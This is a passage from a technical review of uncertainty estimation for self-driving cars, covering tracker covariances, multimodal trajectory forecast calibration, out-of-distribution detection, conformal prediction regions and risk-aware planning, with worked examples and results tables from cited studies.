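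Other experiments also show no simple link between likelihoods and tracking performance. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) sets R from the spread among duplicate boxes, a measure that produced extremely poor likelihoods in Feng and colleagues' tests. It still raised HOTA, a combined tracking score, from 53.8% to 55.8% on videos of dancers, though it tended to hurt performance in dense crowds. A poorly scaled R can still help if it is larger for the worse detections.

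In simulated driving scenes, Su and colleagues found that matching by likelihood had no effect with the detector's raw standard deviations. After they multiplied these by a conformal factor, the same matching raised MOTA from 52.6% to 53.5%. Scale mattered, but the scaled values aren't standard deviations. For a perfectly calibrated Gaussian detector and a 90% target, the factor would be 1.645, which makes the measurement covariance R 2.7 times too large.

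Calibrated covariances are useful even when they don't improve tracking accuracy, because a planner may use them to decide how much room to leave.

### Errors that persist across frames

Even a correct R can produce an overconfident track, because the standard filter treats each frame's error as independent. Suppose the distance error for a parked car has a variance of 1 m² in every frame. Half of this is fresh noise, and the other half stays the same from frame to frame, perhaps because a van hides the car's rear or the LiDAR has shifted. With R = 1, no process noise and a vague starting estimate, the results are:

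| Frames | Reported variance (m²) | Actual variance (m²) | Reported standard deviation (m) | Actual standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Although the detector is perfectly calibrated in every frame, the track's reported standard deviation is seven times too small after 100 frames. Process noise limits how far the reported variance falls but does not remove the error shared across frames.

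Errors can also fade slowly or repeat. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues show that the width of a pedestrian's box oscillates as the person walks. If errors in successive frames have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays exponentially as frames get further apart, a long series contains only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent frames.

Persistent errors may be one reason Osterburg and colleagues got an NEES of 42 to 52, instead of 9, when they took both Q and R directly from data. Their experiment did not isolate the cause, and occasional very large errors could have the same effect.

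Developers can enlarge R to compensate, or keep the shared error separate. Roberts and colleagues do this across cameras by splitting R into an independent part and a part R_pose for calibration errors common to all detections:

P_fused = (Σ_m R_indep,m⁻¹)⁻¹ + R_pose

Adding cameras then shrinks only the independent part of the error. The problem remains over time, because the Kalman update still treats the pose error as new in each frame.

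### When the class changes

Class probabilities have the same weakness. A detector might assign 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "cyclist" in each of ten frames. If the tracker starts from even odds and combines the frames as independent evidence, the probability of "pedestrian" rises to 0.98. But if all ten frames show the same ambiguous outline, the justified probability may still be about 0.6.

A change of class can also break a track. In the tracker that Osterburg and colleagues adapted, the first matching stage takes class into account. If a tracker never allows matches between different classes, then when the detector relabels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the tracker starts a new track, and the old one continues without detections until it is deleted. The new track has no motion history. If it starts at zero velocity, a forecast for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 2.8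 metres off after two seconds. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had discarded motion history after class changes.

Keeping identity separate from class avoids this reset. The tracker can retain the position and velocity, update the class probabilities, and adjust Q and R to match. It can also run several motion models at once, as Autoware does for pedestrians and bicycles.

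### Passing the covariance to a forecaster

Most forecasters ignore the tracker's covariance, so Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) added it to the inputs of Trajectron++ in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*. This alone did not change the uncertainty of the model's forecasts. They attribute the result to the training objective, which rewards a very narrow distribution centered exactly on the true position.

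That explanation is incomplete, because over many examples likelihood training also penalises distributions narrower than the typical error. But it rewards a wider forecast for a large input covariance only if such inputs come with larger errors. Ivanovic and colleagues obtained covariances for their real-world data by running Kalman filters on the recorded tracks, so the covariances may not match the errors in those tracks. During training, Da Silva Martins and colleagues instead add artificial errors that persist from frame to frame, and they report more accurate forecasts on pedestrian videos.

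Ivanovic and colleagues changed the objective. Leaving out the terms inherited from Trajectron++, training maximises:

log p(y) − D(p, N(y, Σ̂))

Here p is the forecast, y the true future position and Σ̂ the tracker's covariance. D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For one coordinate with error r, forecast variance s and tracker variance τ²:

D = r²/(4(s + τ²)) + ½ log[(s + τ²)/(2√(sτ²))]

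If the average squared error is 0.05 m², maximising likelihood alone gives a forecast variance of 0.05 m². With a tracker variance of 0.2 m², the added term in the new objective raises this to about 0.07 m².

The team tested the method on simulated particles, the pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY, and nuScenes, and reported better-calibrated forecasts. In the particle simulation, its negative log-likelihood at 0.6 seconds was somewhat worse than that of plain Trajectron++ (−4.12 versus −4.68).

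The method depends on the tracker's covariance being realistic. If the tracker in the example reported a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the best forecast variance would stay at about 0.05. A tracker as overconfident as the most accurate version of CANMOT would therefore barely widen the forecasts.

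## Probabilities over possible future paths

A track gives a road user's position and speed, but not what its driver will do next. Two cars can reach an intersection with the same position, speed and history, and one may go straight while the other turns. A forecaster that outputs a single path tends to place it between the two routes, where neither car will drive. Many forecasters therefore output several paths, called modes, each with a probability.

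*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of this approach, which Uber's self-driving group tested on a closed course. The method draws the map and nearby road users from above in an image covering 60 by 60 metres. A network combines this image with the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and outputs M paths. Each path consists of H future positions, with two coordinates apiece, and one raw score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For three six-second paths with ten positions per second, the network outputs 3 × (2 × 60 + 1) = 363 numbers for each road user.

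### Winner-takes-all training

A recording contains only one future for each situation, so the training loss has to specify what happens to the paths that the car did not take. One option is to weight each path's error by its probability:

L = Σ_m p_m d_m

Here d_m is the average distance between path m and the true path. For situations that the network can't tell apart, this loss is lowest when the path with the smallest average error gets all the probability, so a second path can't reduce it further. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a network trained with this loss to predict three paths did no better than a single-path forecaster, with an error after six seconds of 4.13 metres compared with 4.14.

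Winner-takes-all training picks out the path closest to the truth, m*, and uses a different loss:

L = −log p_m* + α d_m*

The first term raises the probability of the closest path at the expense of the others. The second, weighted by α, moves only the closest path towards the true path. One path gradually specialises in driving straight on and another in turning. With three paths, the error after six seconds fell to 2.31 metres. This error is measured on the best path among those with a probability of at least 0.2, which favours models that predict several different paths.

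The loss also trains the network to predict how often each of its own paths will be the one closest to the truth. Suppose that in a group of similar situations, the path on which a pedestrian crosses is closest 70% of the time and the path on which they wait is closest 30%. The average of −log p is then lowest when the network gives these paths probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

In winner-takes-all training, a path that never wins gets no position updates, and two similar paths can split the wins. *ModeSeq* (2024) cites complaints that this training produces overlapping paths and confidence scores that are hard to tell apart. It instead orders the paths and rewards the first one that is close enough to the true path. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, close enough means ending within 2 metres of the true final position. A path's score then describes its chance of being the first that is close enough,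 rather than the closest.

Later processing can change the meaning of the probabilities again. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu et al., 2026) reports that well-known forecasters such as Wayformer and MTR commonly start with 64 paths and reduce them to five or six. Wayformer merges similar paths, while a version of MTR uses non-maximum suppression, as detectors do for duplicate boxes. Suppose ten similar crossing paths have a probability of 0.07 each and a single waiting path has 0.3. Merging the crossing paths and adding their probabilities gives 0.7 for crossing. Non-maximum suppression keeps only one crossing path, with 0.07. If the software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, crossing gets 0.19 and waiting gets 0.81.

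### What a calibrated mode probability means

If a forecaster's mode probabilities are calibrated, about 30% of the paths it assigns a probability of 0.3 turn out to be right. This definition requires a criterion for when a path counts as right.

Cui and colleagues counted a predicted path as correct if it was the closest of those predicted to the path the vehicle actually took. They grouped the paths by predicted probability and calculated how often the paths in each group were correct. With three paths per vehicle, these frequencies were close to the predicted probabilities, so they concluded that the probabilities were well calibrated.

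One of the listed paths is always the closest, however far it is from the truth. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 cars a probability of 0.8 for going straight and 0.2 for turning right, and the cars end up as follows:

| Final position | Straight path closest | Right-turn path closest |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 m of the closest path | 700 | 150 |
| More than 2 m away | 100 | 50 |

The straight path is closest for 800 cars and the right turn for 200, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated for which path is closest. But 150 cars end up more than 2 metres from both paths, perhaps because they stopped or turned left. A planner that assumed these were the only two possible paths would not account for those cars.

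A path several metres off still counts as correct in the calibration plot if the other paths were worse. The errors that Cui and colleagues report suggest that this matters in practice. With three paths, the average error after six seconds was 2.2 metres for vehicles going straight, 4.1 for left turns and 5.2 for right turns. In about 95% of the test cases the vehicle went roughly straight, so the plot is also weak evidence about turns.

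A stricter test counts a predicted path as right only if it comes within a fixed distance of the true path. The forecaster must then reserve some probability for futures outside its list of predicted paths. Another test checks whether the true position falls inside a predicted region as often as the region's stated probability implies. *DD-MDN* (2026), a pedestrian forecaster, is designed for this second kind of calibration. It trains a mixture of Gaussians with the negative log-likelihood at each future step, which rewards placing probability at the true position instead of on the predicted path nearest to it.

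The number of paths affects how a planner should read the probabilities. When Cui and colleagues allowed four paths, the straight path split into a fast and a slow version. If each version has a probability of 0.4, the probability of going straight is 0.8. But a planner that considers each path separately might conclude that a turn with a probability of 0.2 is half as likely as going straight.

### Tests of current forecasters

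The review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that most work on forecasting several possible paths rarely checks whether the predicted probabilities or variances match what happens.

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) indirectly tests forecasters' predicted distributions on Waymo's motion dataset. It uses each forecaster's full distribution to choose the paths that should score best on a given metric if that distribution is right. A worse score suggests that the distribution is wrong. MTR's scores consistently improved, but QCNet, another widely used forecaster, did worse on minFDE, the final error of the closest path. The paper attributes this to QCNet's poor predictive distributions. However, the test can't separate wrong mode probabilities from wrong spreads around each path, and QCNet was designed for a different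 benchmark.

The same paper compared training losses for its own forecaster. With paths chosen in this way, training with a likelihood for each time step consistently beat winner-takes-all training. This is some evidence that winner-takes-all training makes a forecaster's probabilities less accurate, even when its best path is good.

### Evidential mode probabilities

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, measured mode calibration directly. They started from HiVT, a transformer-based forecaster, and replaced its outputs with the two evidential distributions described earlier for detectors. A normal-inverse-gamma distribution describes each future coordinate, and a Dirichlet distribution describes the mode probabilities. As before, the probability of a mode is p_k = α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters α_k. The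 classification loss, leaving out a KL penalty, is:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)

Here y_k is 1 for the correct mode and 0 for the others. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the second sum is 0.42/(S + 1), which is 0.038 when S is 10 and 0.004 when S is 100. The network can therefore always lower this part of the loss by outputting a larger S, which represents more evidence, whatever the data contain. Only the KL penalty limits S, and developers choose its weight. As with evidential detectors, the network can learn good probabilities without learning how much evidence supports them.

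The table's results on Argoverse 1 and its larger successor, Argoverse 2, fit that view. The weighted error is the average distance from the true path over all modes, weighted by their probabilities. The retention score is the area under the retention curve for this error. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Calibration error, Argoverse 1 | Weighted error, Argoverse 1 (m) | Retention score, Argoverse 1 | Weighted error, Argoverse 2 (m) | Retention score, Argoverse 2 |
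|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.04 | 1.85 | 0.74 | 2.91 | 1.13 |
| HiVT with a separate error predictor | 0.04 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 2.91 | 1.09 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 3.44 | 1.30 |
| Ensemble | 0.04 | 2.09 | 0.78 | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| Evidential positions | 0.05 | 1.88 | 0.74 | 2.87 | 1.09 |
| Evidential positions and modes | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.75 | 2.98 | 1.16 |

The Dirichlet output almost eliminated the calibration error on Argoverse 1, and Marvi and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.01 on Argoverse 2. Compared with evidential positions alone, however, it slightly raised the weighted error on both datasets and made the uncertainty slightly worse at identifying bad forecasts. A separate network trained to predict HiVT's errors identified bad forecasts at least as well as either evidential version. The calibration error presumably treats the closest path as correct, so it has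 the same weakness as the 2018 plot.

The ensemble and dropout results may understate how well those methods perform. Together, their runs produced 30 paths per road user, which Marvi and colleagues clustered and averaged. As with ensembles of detectors, an average can fall between two real alternatives. The evidential forecaster's clearest advantage was speed. It took 5.6 milliseconds per forecast, almost nine times as fast as the sampling methods.

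Marvi and colleagues also looked at individual scenes. Uncertainty tended to be high where a driver's next move depended on someone else, such as a pedestrian the driver might yield to. The largest errors mostly involved fast vehicles on straight roads, where a small error in speed can put the predicted position off by many metres. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a single uncertainty value may not identify both undecided drivers and large position errors. All the tests used data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the calibration holds when the data distribution shifts.

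### Forecasting under controlled shifts

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested forecasters under shift by dividing about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's motion dataset in new ways. In each division, 70% of the scenarios serve for training, 15% for validation on familiar data and 15% for a shifted test. A random division serves as a control. The three shifted tests are:

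- BackgroundAgents, which holds out the scenarios with the most road users that human annotators considered irrelevant to the automated car's behaviour. The test then removes those road users from the input, which ideally should not change the forecast.
- EgoSafeShift, which holds out the scenarios with the highest safety-relevance scores, where other road users' paths are more likely to conflict with the car's.
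- Environments, which converts each map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most distinct groups. These turn out to be mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

Navarro and colleagues trained four transformer-based forecasters, with 1.5 to 27.2 million parameters, and a simple forecaster that uses only the vehicle's own past motion. Their BrierFDE is the brier-minFDE defined earlier, so subtracting minFDE leaves the average of (1 − p)², where p is the closest path's probability. The table shows BackgroundAgents results for six paths per forecast, with familiar data before the arrow and shifted data after it. A miss means that none of the six paths came close enough to the true one.

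| Forecaster | minFDE (m) | BrierFDE | Probability term | Misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 | 3.32 → 4.04 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 38 → 51 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 → 5.45 | 4.88 → 6.02 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 51 → 66 |
| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.90 → 3.49 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 41 → 54 |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 | 3.75 → 4.55 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 40 → 50 |

Wayformer's probability term of 0.48 is equivalent to always giving the closest path a probability of 0.31. Under the shift, the term rose to 0.54, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.26. Most of the increase in BrierFDE came from worse paths, but the probabilities also became less informative.

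AutoBot's probability term is about 0.694 in every test, shifted or not. This is (1 − 1/6)², the value for a forecaster that gives each of its six paths the same probability. AutoBot's probabilities in this experiment therefore appear to have no sharpness, meaning they contain no information about which path is more likely. They would still look perfectly calibrated in a plot like the one from 2018, because exactly one in six listed paths is the closest.

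The probability term can rise without calibration getting worse, because road users became harder to predict and the forecaster correctly spread its probability more evenly. For example, the expected term is 0.21 for two modes with calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.25 if the two modes are equally likely. Distinguishing this effect from worse calibration would require calibration curves for familiar and shifted scenes, which Navarro and colleagues do not report.

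The other shifts had smaller effects on Wayformer. Its minFDE rose from 2.11 to 2.36 metres on EgoSafeShift and from 2.72 to 2.93 metres on Environments, and its probability term rose by 0.01 and 0.04 respectively. But in the safety-relevant scenes, predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path in 6.6% of scenarios, up from 5.2%, so changes in average error can understate changes in predicted conflicts.

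Average errors changed by less than 1% under the random control division, which supports the claim that the shifts caused the losses. However, each forecaster had only one training run per division, so small differences between forecasters may be due to chance. BackgroundAgents also combines two changes, because its test scenes were unusually crowded and then had part of the crowd removed.

### Recognising unfamiliar motion

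Large-scale testing of forecasters on unfamiliar data goes back to *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark with 600,000 scenes recorded by the Russian company Yandex. *Shifts* suggested that a vehicle could respond to high uncertainty by driving more cautiously or asking a remote operator for help. The training data leave out some of the cities and all rain, sleet and snow. According to *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), 9,939 of the 36,804 test sequences, or 27%, are shifted.

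Early methods could barely recognise these sequences. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) lists AUROCs of 51–53% for the benchmark's own baselines (guessing gives 50%) and 56.8% for the 2023 method, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the forecaster's internal features. Using five networks instead of one gave no improvement.

Their own method uses the fact that the car has already observed how the recent past turned out. It works in four steps:

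1. The software splits the last five seconds of a vehicle's motion into an earlier and a later half, and stretches each to the length the network expects.
2. The forecaster's encoder, with its weights unchanged, processes the earlier half together with the surrounding scene.
3. A new decoder, trained for this purpose on familiar data, predicts the later half as a mixture of Gaussians. Since the car has observed that half, the software can calculate the negative log-likelihood, L_past.
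4. The shift score is the size of the gradient of this loss with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer:

S = ‖∂L_past/∂h‖

The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the network's internal representation, and it can rank inputs differently from the loss. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with error r and standard deviation σ, the loss is r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², and its gradient with respect to the predicted mean has size |r|/σ². When the error and standard deviation are both 1 metre, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. When both are 0.2 metres, the loss is lower, at −1.1, but the gradient is 5.

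On Shifts, the gradient score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss alone reached 51.0%. Gradients from networks that reconstruct the past instead of forecasting the future reached at most 57.5%. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute in a simulator, which would leave time for the other stages.

An AUROC of 71% is a clear improvement but still weak for a warning signal. If the scores of familiar and shifted sequences followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted sequences would also flag about 81% of the familiar ones.

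On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast vehicles from the training data and treated them as unfamiliar in the test. The AUROCs were 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%, ahead of all the baselines. But unfamiliar inputs often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts, so these AUROCs seem to depend on knowing whether large or small gradients indicate unfamiliar input. A monitor that treated large gradients as suspicious, as it should on Shifts, would do worse than guessing if the relationship were reversed. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so many examples kept the forecaster from training properly, and they found the Argoverse results less stable between runs.

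They also used the score to predict collisions one second ahead in a driving simulator. At intersections, the AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative. The monitor learned only from collision-free episodes of one simulated driver, so its task was much narrower than recognising unfamiliar traffic on real roads.

Large forecast errors also occur in normal traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that forecast errors fall into a low-error and a high-error regime, and that traffic switches between the two over time. The high-error regime accounted for 5.9% to 42.3% of the errors, depending on the forecaster and dataset. A monitor with one fixed error limit could mistake an ordinary switch between regimes for a distribution shift.

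### Conformal regions around forecasts

Conformal prediction can put a region around a forecast without relying on its mode probabilities. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 49,787 vehicle paths from nuScenes. Its deliberately simple forecaster assumes each vehicle will keep its current speed and heading for six seconds. The median error in final position is 9.4 metres. With 1,000 calibration paths and a 90% coverage target, the conformal region is a circle of 24.0-metre radius around the predicted final position.

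Average coverage was 90.1%, as the theory predicts, but a developer has only one calibration set, and only 55% of the sets that Long and colleagues drew gave at least 90% coverage. Corrections that achieve at least 90% coverage for about nine in ten sets or more increased the radius to between 24.8 and 26.8 metres.

The 90th-percentile error of a constant-velocity forecast was almost the same in Boston (23.9 metres) and Singapore (23.7 metres). Long and colleagues explain that this error depends more on how vehicles move than on the city. The result is only weak evidence that learned forecasters would perform similarly across cities, because they can pick up local habits and road layouts that a constant-velocity rule ignores.

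A change of manoeuvre had a much larger effect. When the calibration set contained only vehicles going straight and the test set only turning ones, the 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. The region calibrated on straight driving contained 66.9% of the turning vehicles. Methods that allow for a shift restored coverage to 90.5–96.9%, with radii of 30 to 37 metres, but engineers must state in advance how large the shift may be. One version used an allowance of 8 metres, which is hard to choose without already knowing how badly the forecaster handles turns.

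For one turning vehicle, Long and colleagues drew a separate circular region for each time step, with a radius of about 1 metre after half a second and about 27 metres after six seconds. The half-second region is small enough to plan around, but the six-second region is as wide as fifteen traffic lanes. On an ordinary two-lane road, a circle that size around an oncoming car would cover the automated car's own lane, and a planner that had to keep out of it could hardly drive. The six-second region is valid, but it mainly shows that a constant-velocity forecast is of little use that far ahead.

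Better forecasts would shrink the region, and so would making it an ellipse, because vehicles are harder to predict along their path than across it. With three predicted paths, Cui and colleagues reported six-second errors of 2.05 metres along the path and 0.46 metres across it. An ellipse with these proportions and the same 27-metre half-length would cover about 510 square metres. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) produces elliptical regions that follow the predicted uncertainty. It calibrates the Mahalanobis distance, calculated with the predicted covariance, instead of the distance in metres, and sets a separate limit for each time step.

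When a road user has distinct options, several small regions cover less unnecessary space than one large one. Suppose a pedestrian will end up within 1 metre of one of two points that are 6 metres apart. Two circles cover 6.3 square metres in total, while a single circle around both covers 50. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) builds regions from several modes in this way and keeps coverage near 90%. It reports volumes many orders of magnitude smaller than those of a single box, but it measures volume over 24 dimensions, where making each edge only two to three times shorter reduces the volume by 7 to 11 orders of magnitude.

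The same paper tested a shift in vehicle speed on nuScenes. Coverage was 89.7% on familiar speeds and 99.8% on unfamiliar ones, so a shift can also make regions needlessly large. A planner might then brake for vehicles that pose no danger.

Calibrating each kind of situation separately can make the regions fit better. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does this for several categories of driving scenario. One category, normal driving, includes both following a slow vehicle and stopping behind another. The approach works if the car can detect the category when it makes the forecast. It helps less with the turning vehicles in the nuScenes test, because the car may not be able to detect a turn until it has begun.

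Separate regions for each time step also don't guarantee that the whole path stays inside them, because the permitted errors add up, as they do for the four coordinates of a box. Twelve half-second steps at 10% each add up to 120%, which leaves no guarantee. One solution is to calibrate on the largest scaled error along each path, so that a single limit applies to every step. *When Environments Shift* (2026) builds on scores of this kind and enlarges the regions to allow for a changed environment. The resulting regions give the planner a guarantee for the whole path, but it has to keep more road clear.

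## Planning with uncertainty and triggering a fallback

A planner can respond to uncertainty by choosing a path that leaves room for error or by switching to a fallback. Choosing how much room to leave requires uncertainty in metres or probabilities, while triggering a fallback requires only a signal that is higher in dangerous moments than in ordinary ones.

### Leaving room for error

Suppose the car plans to pass the pedestrian at the crosswalk with a gap of 1.5 metres. The forecast of the person's sideways position has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The two overlap if the person ends up more than 1.5 metres closer than forecast:

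P(overlap) = Φ(−1.5/σ)

The chance of overlap is 0.13% if σ is 0.5 metres and 6.7% if σ is 1 metre. If the forecaster reports a σ of 0.5 metres when the true value is 1 metre, the planner underestimates the risk by a factor of about 50, predicting about one overlap in 1,000 such passes instead of 67.

A chance constraint sets an upper limit δ on this probability. *When Environments Shift*, which applies conformal prediction to planning, writes it for a whole drive:

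P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for all t) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x_t is the car's state, Y_t the positions of the other road users, and c the distance between them minus a safety margin. Among paths that satisfy the constraint, the planner looks for the one with the lowest total penalty, which may include travel time or hard braking. For a single pass with a limit of 0.2%, the gap must be at least 2.88σ. That is 1.44 metres if σ is 0.5 and 2.88 metres if σ is 1, so a planner using the understated σ of 0.5 would accept the 1.5-metre gap.

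If the error isn't Gaussian, a gap of three standard deviations guarantees only that the risk is at most 10%.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision but ignores its severity. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for both by averaging the loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For example, two plans that each have a 1% chance of a collision, one at 10 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, both satisfy a 1% chance constraint. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the average impact speed is 2 km/h for the first plan and 10 km/h for the second. CVaR needs a realistic σ just as much as a chance constraint does. In the worst 5% of passes with the pedestrian, the average gap is 0.47 metres if σ is 0.5, but if σ is 1, the car and pedestrian overlap by an average of 0.56 metres.

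Chance constraints and CVaR both require a probability distribution, while worst-case planning over an ensemble requires only that several networks score the same plans. The planner then chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied the worst-case rule to networks that imitate an expert driver. Network k gives each candidate path y in a scene x a log-likelihood, which measures how plausible it is that the expert would have driven that path. Leaving out a term for reaching the destination, the planner chooses:

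y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Suppose three networks score two plans for an unfamiliar junction:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Average of lowest two | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −8 |
| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Here, averaging all the scores favours driving on, while the worst-case rule and the average of the lowest two scores, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), both favour slowing down. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR for cases in which needlessly low scores from one network would otherwise rule out useful plans. None of these rules helps if all the networks give the same dangerous path a high score.

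The team tested the planner on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town and then drove in places with features absent from their training data. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
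| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The ensemble helped, but these results don't show that worst-case planning is better than averaging. On roundabouts the difference was two runs out of 50, and on hills averaging did better by four runs out of 40. Even the best planner failed on most roundabouts.

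The team also recorded uncertainty four seconds before crashes, in 50 crash scenes for each planner. The ensemble's disagreement about the chosen path was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. An adaptive version hands control to an expert when disagreement exceeds a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. The team set the threshold to limit missed warnings, but this does not limit false ones. The expert in the tests was the simulator's autopilot, so they did not include the delay of waiting for a busy human.

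### Slowing down on a test track

The racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* used uncertainty more directly. A classifier sorted the track ahead into seven classes, from a hard left turn to a hard right, and the software cut the requested speed according to the entropy of the class probabilities:

| Entropy | Speed allowed (% of request) |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90 |
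| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80 |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60 |
| 2.6 or more | 0 |

On a track with randomly placed and fallen cones, the car slowed for long periods and often almost stopped. On a normal track it mostly kept its speed, although brief peaks in entropy caused near-stops later in the run. The software applied the rule at every time step, without checking whether the uncertainty lasted.

These thresholds are high, given that entropy over seven classes can't exceed 2.81 bits. A classifier split evenly between a hard left and a hard right has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the car would approach that turn at full requested speed. A planner also has to check whether the remaining possibilities call for different actions.

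The study shows that a real vehicle can adjust its speed to a network's uncertainty. It compares requested and adjusted speeds but not crashes or departures from the track, so it doesn't show that the car became safer.

### When the plan changes the traffic

The car's own behaviour can make a conformal region invalid by changing how other drivers act. Suppose engineers calibrate forecasts while the car merges assertively and other drivers usually yield. They then add conformal margins, which make the car wait for larger gaps. Drivers who would have yielded now go first, so the forecast errors measured during calibration no longer represent the traffic around the car.

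Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. Their remedy is to calibrate repeatedly. They run the car with its current margin q, collect new interactions, calculate the conformal margin q̂ for them, and move part of the way towards it:

q_new = (1 − γ)q + γq̂

The process stops when the margin hardly changes between iterations. It is certain to settle if L_CP · L_MPC < 1, where L_MPC limits how much a change in the margin can alter the traffic, and L_CP limits how much a change in the traffic can alter the calculated margin. If the product is 0.5, widening the margin by 1 metre changes the next margin by at most 0.5 metres, the one after that by at most 0.25 metres, and so on. If the product is 1.2, the changes may grow.

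Binny and Dixit tested this in simulations with two and three vehicles. In the two-vehicle simulations, only one vehicle used conformal regions, and up to 15% of positions could fall outside them. In the three-vehicle simulations, all the vehicles used conformal regions, and the limit was 10%. All figures are percentages, and success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

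| Method | Outside, two vehicles | Collisions | Success | Outside, three vehicles | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Calibrated once | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Calibrated repeatedly, forecaster retrained | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

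Calibrating only once, which ignores how other drivers react, produced regions that were far too wide with two vehicles and far too narrow with three. The wide regions sometimes left the two vehicles in a deadlock. A developer therefore can't assume that ignoring other drivers' reactions is the cautious choice.

Repeated calibration brought coverage much closer to the target, but with three vehicles it missed the target slightly and did not improve success unless the forecaster was also retrained. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining, the regions began to change again, so the process had not stabilized. Each round also requires driving with an unfinished controller, and in the two-vehicle test with retraining, the first round's controller collided in 3% of runs. A developer would therefore have to run these rounds in simulation, with simulated drivers that react as real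 ones do.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes that come from outside, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. The car measures a quantity that describes the current conditions, and a generative network produces synthetic forecast errors for those conditions. The planner calculates the usual conformal limit C from them and adds an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors:

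C_rob = C + Δ(r)

Here r is the largest difference the engineers allow for. With the distance measure used in the tests, r is in effect the most any error can grow, so a limit of 1.0 and an r of 0.3 give 1.3.

The safety guarantee requires r to be large enough and the planner to find a path that avoids every region at every step. In dense traffic there may be no such path, and the guarantee does not cover what the car should do then.

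The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with one car and two moving obstacles. They covered the five sets of conditions used to train the generative network and five new ones. When the car planned only once, at the start, regions from fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage got worse, because the car could correct its path as the obstacles moved. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the regions are valid. The robust regions met the 90% coverage target in all ten sets of conditions, with almost no collisions.

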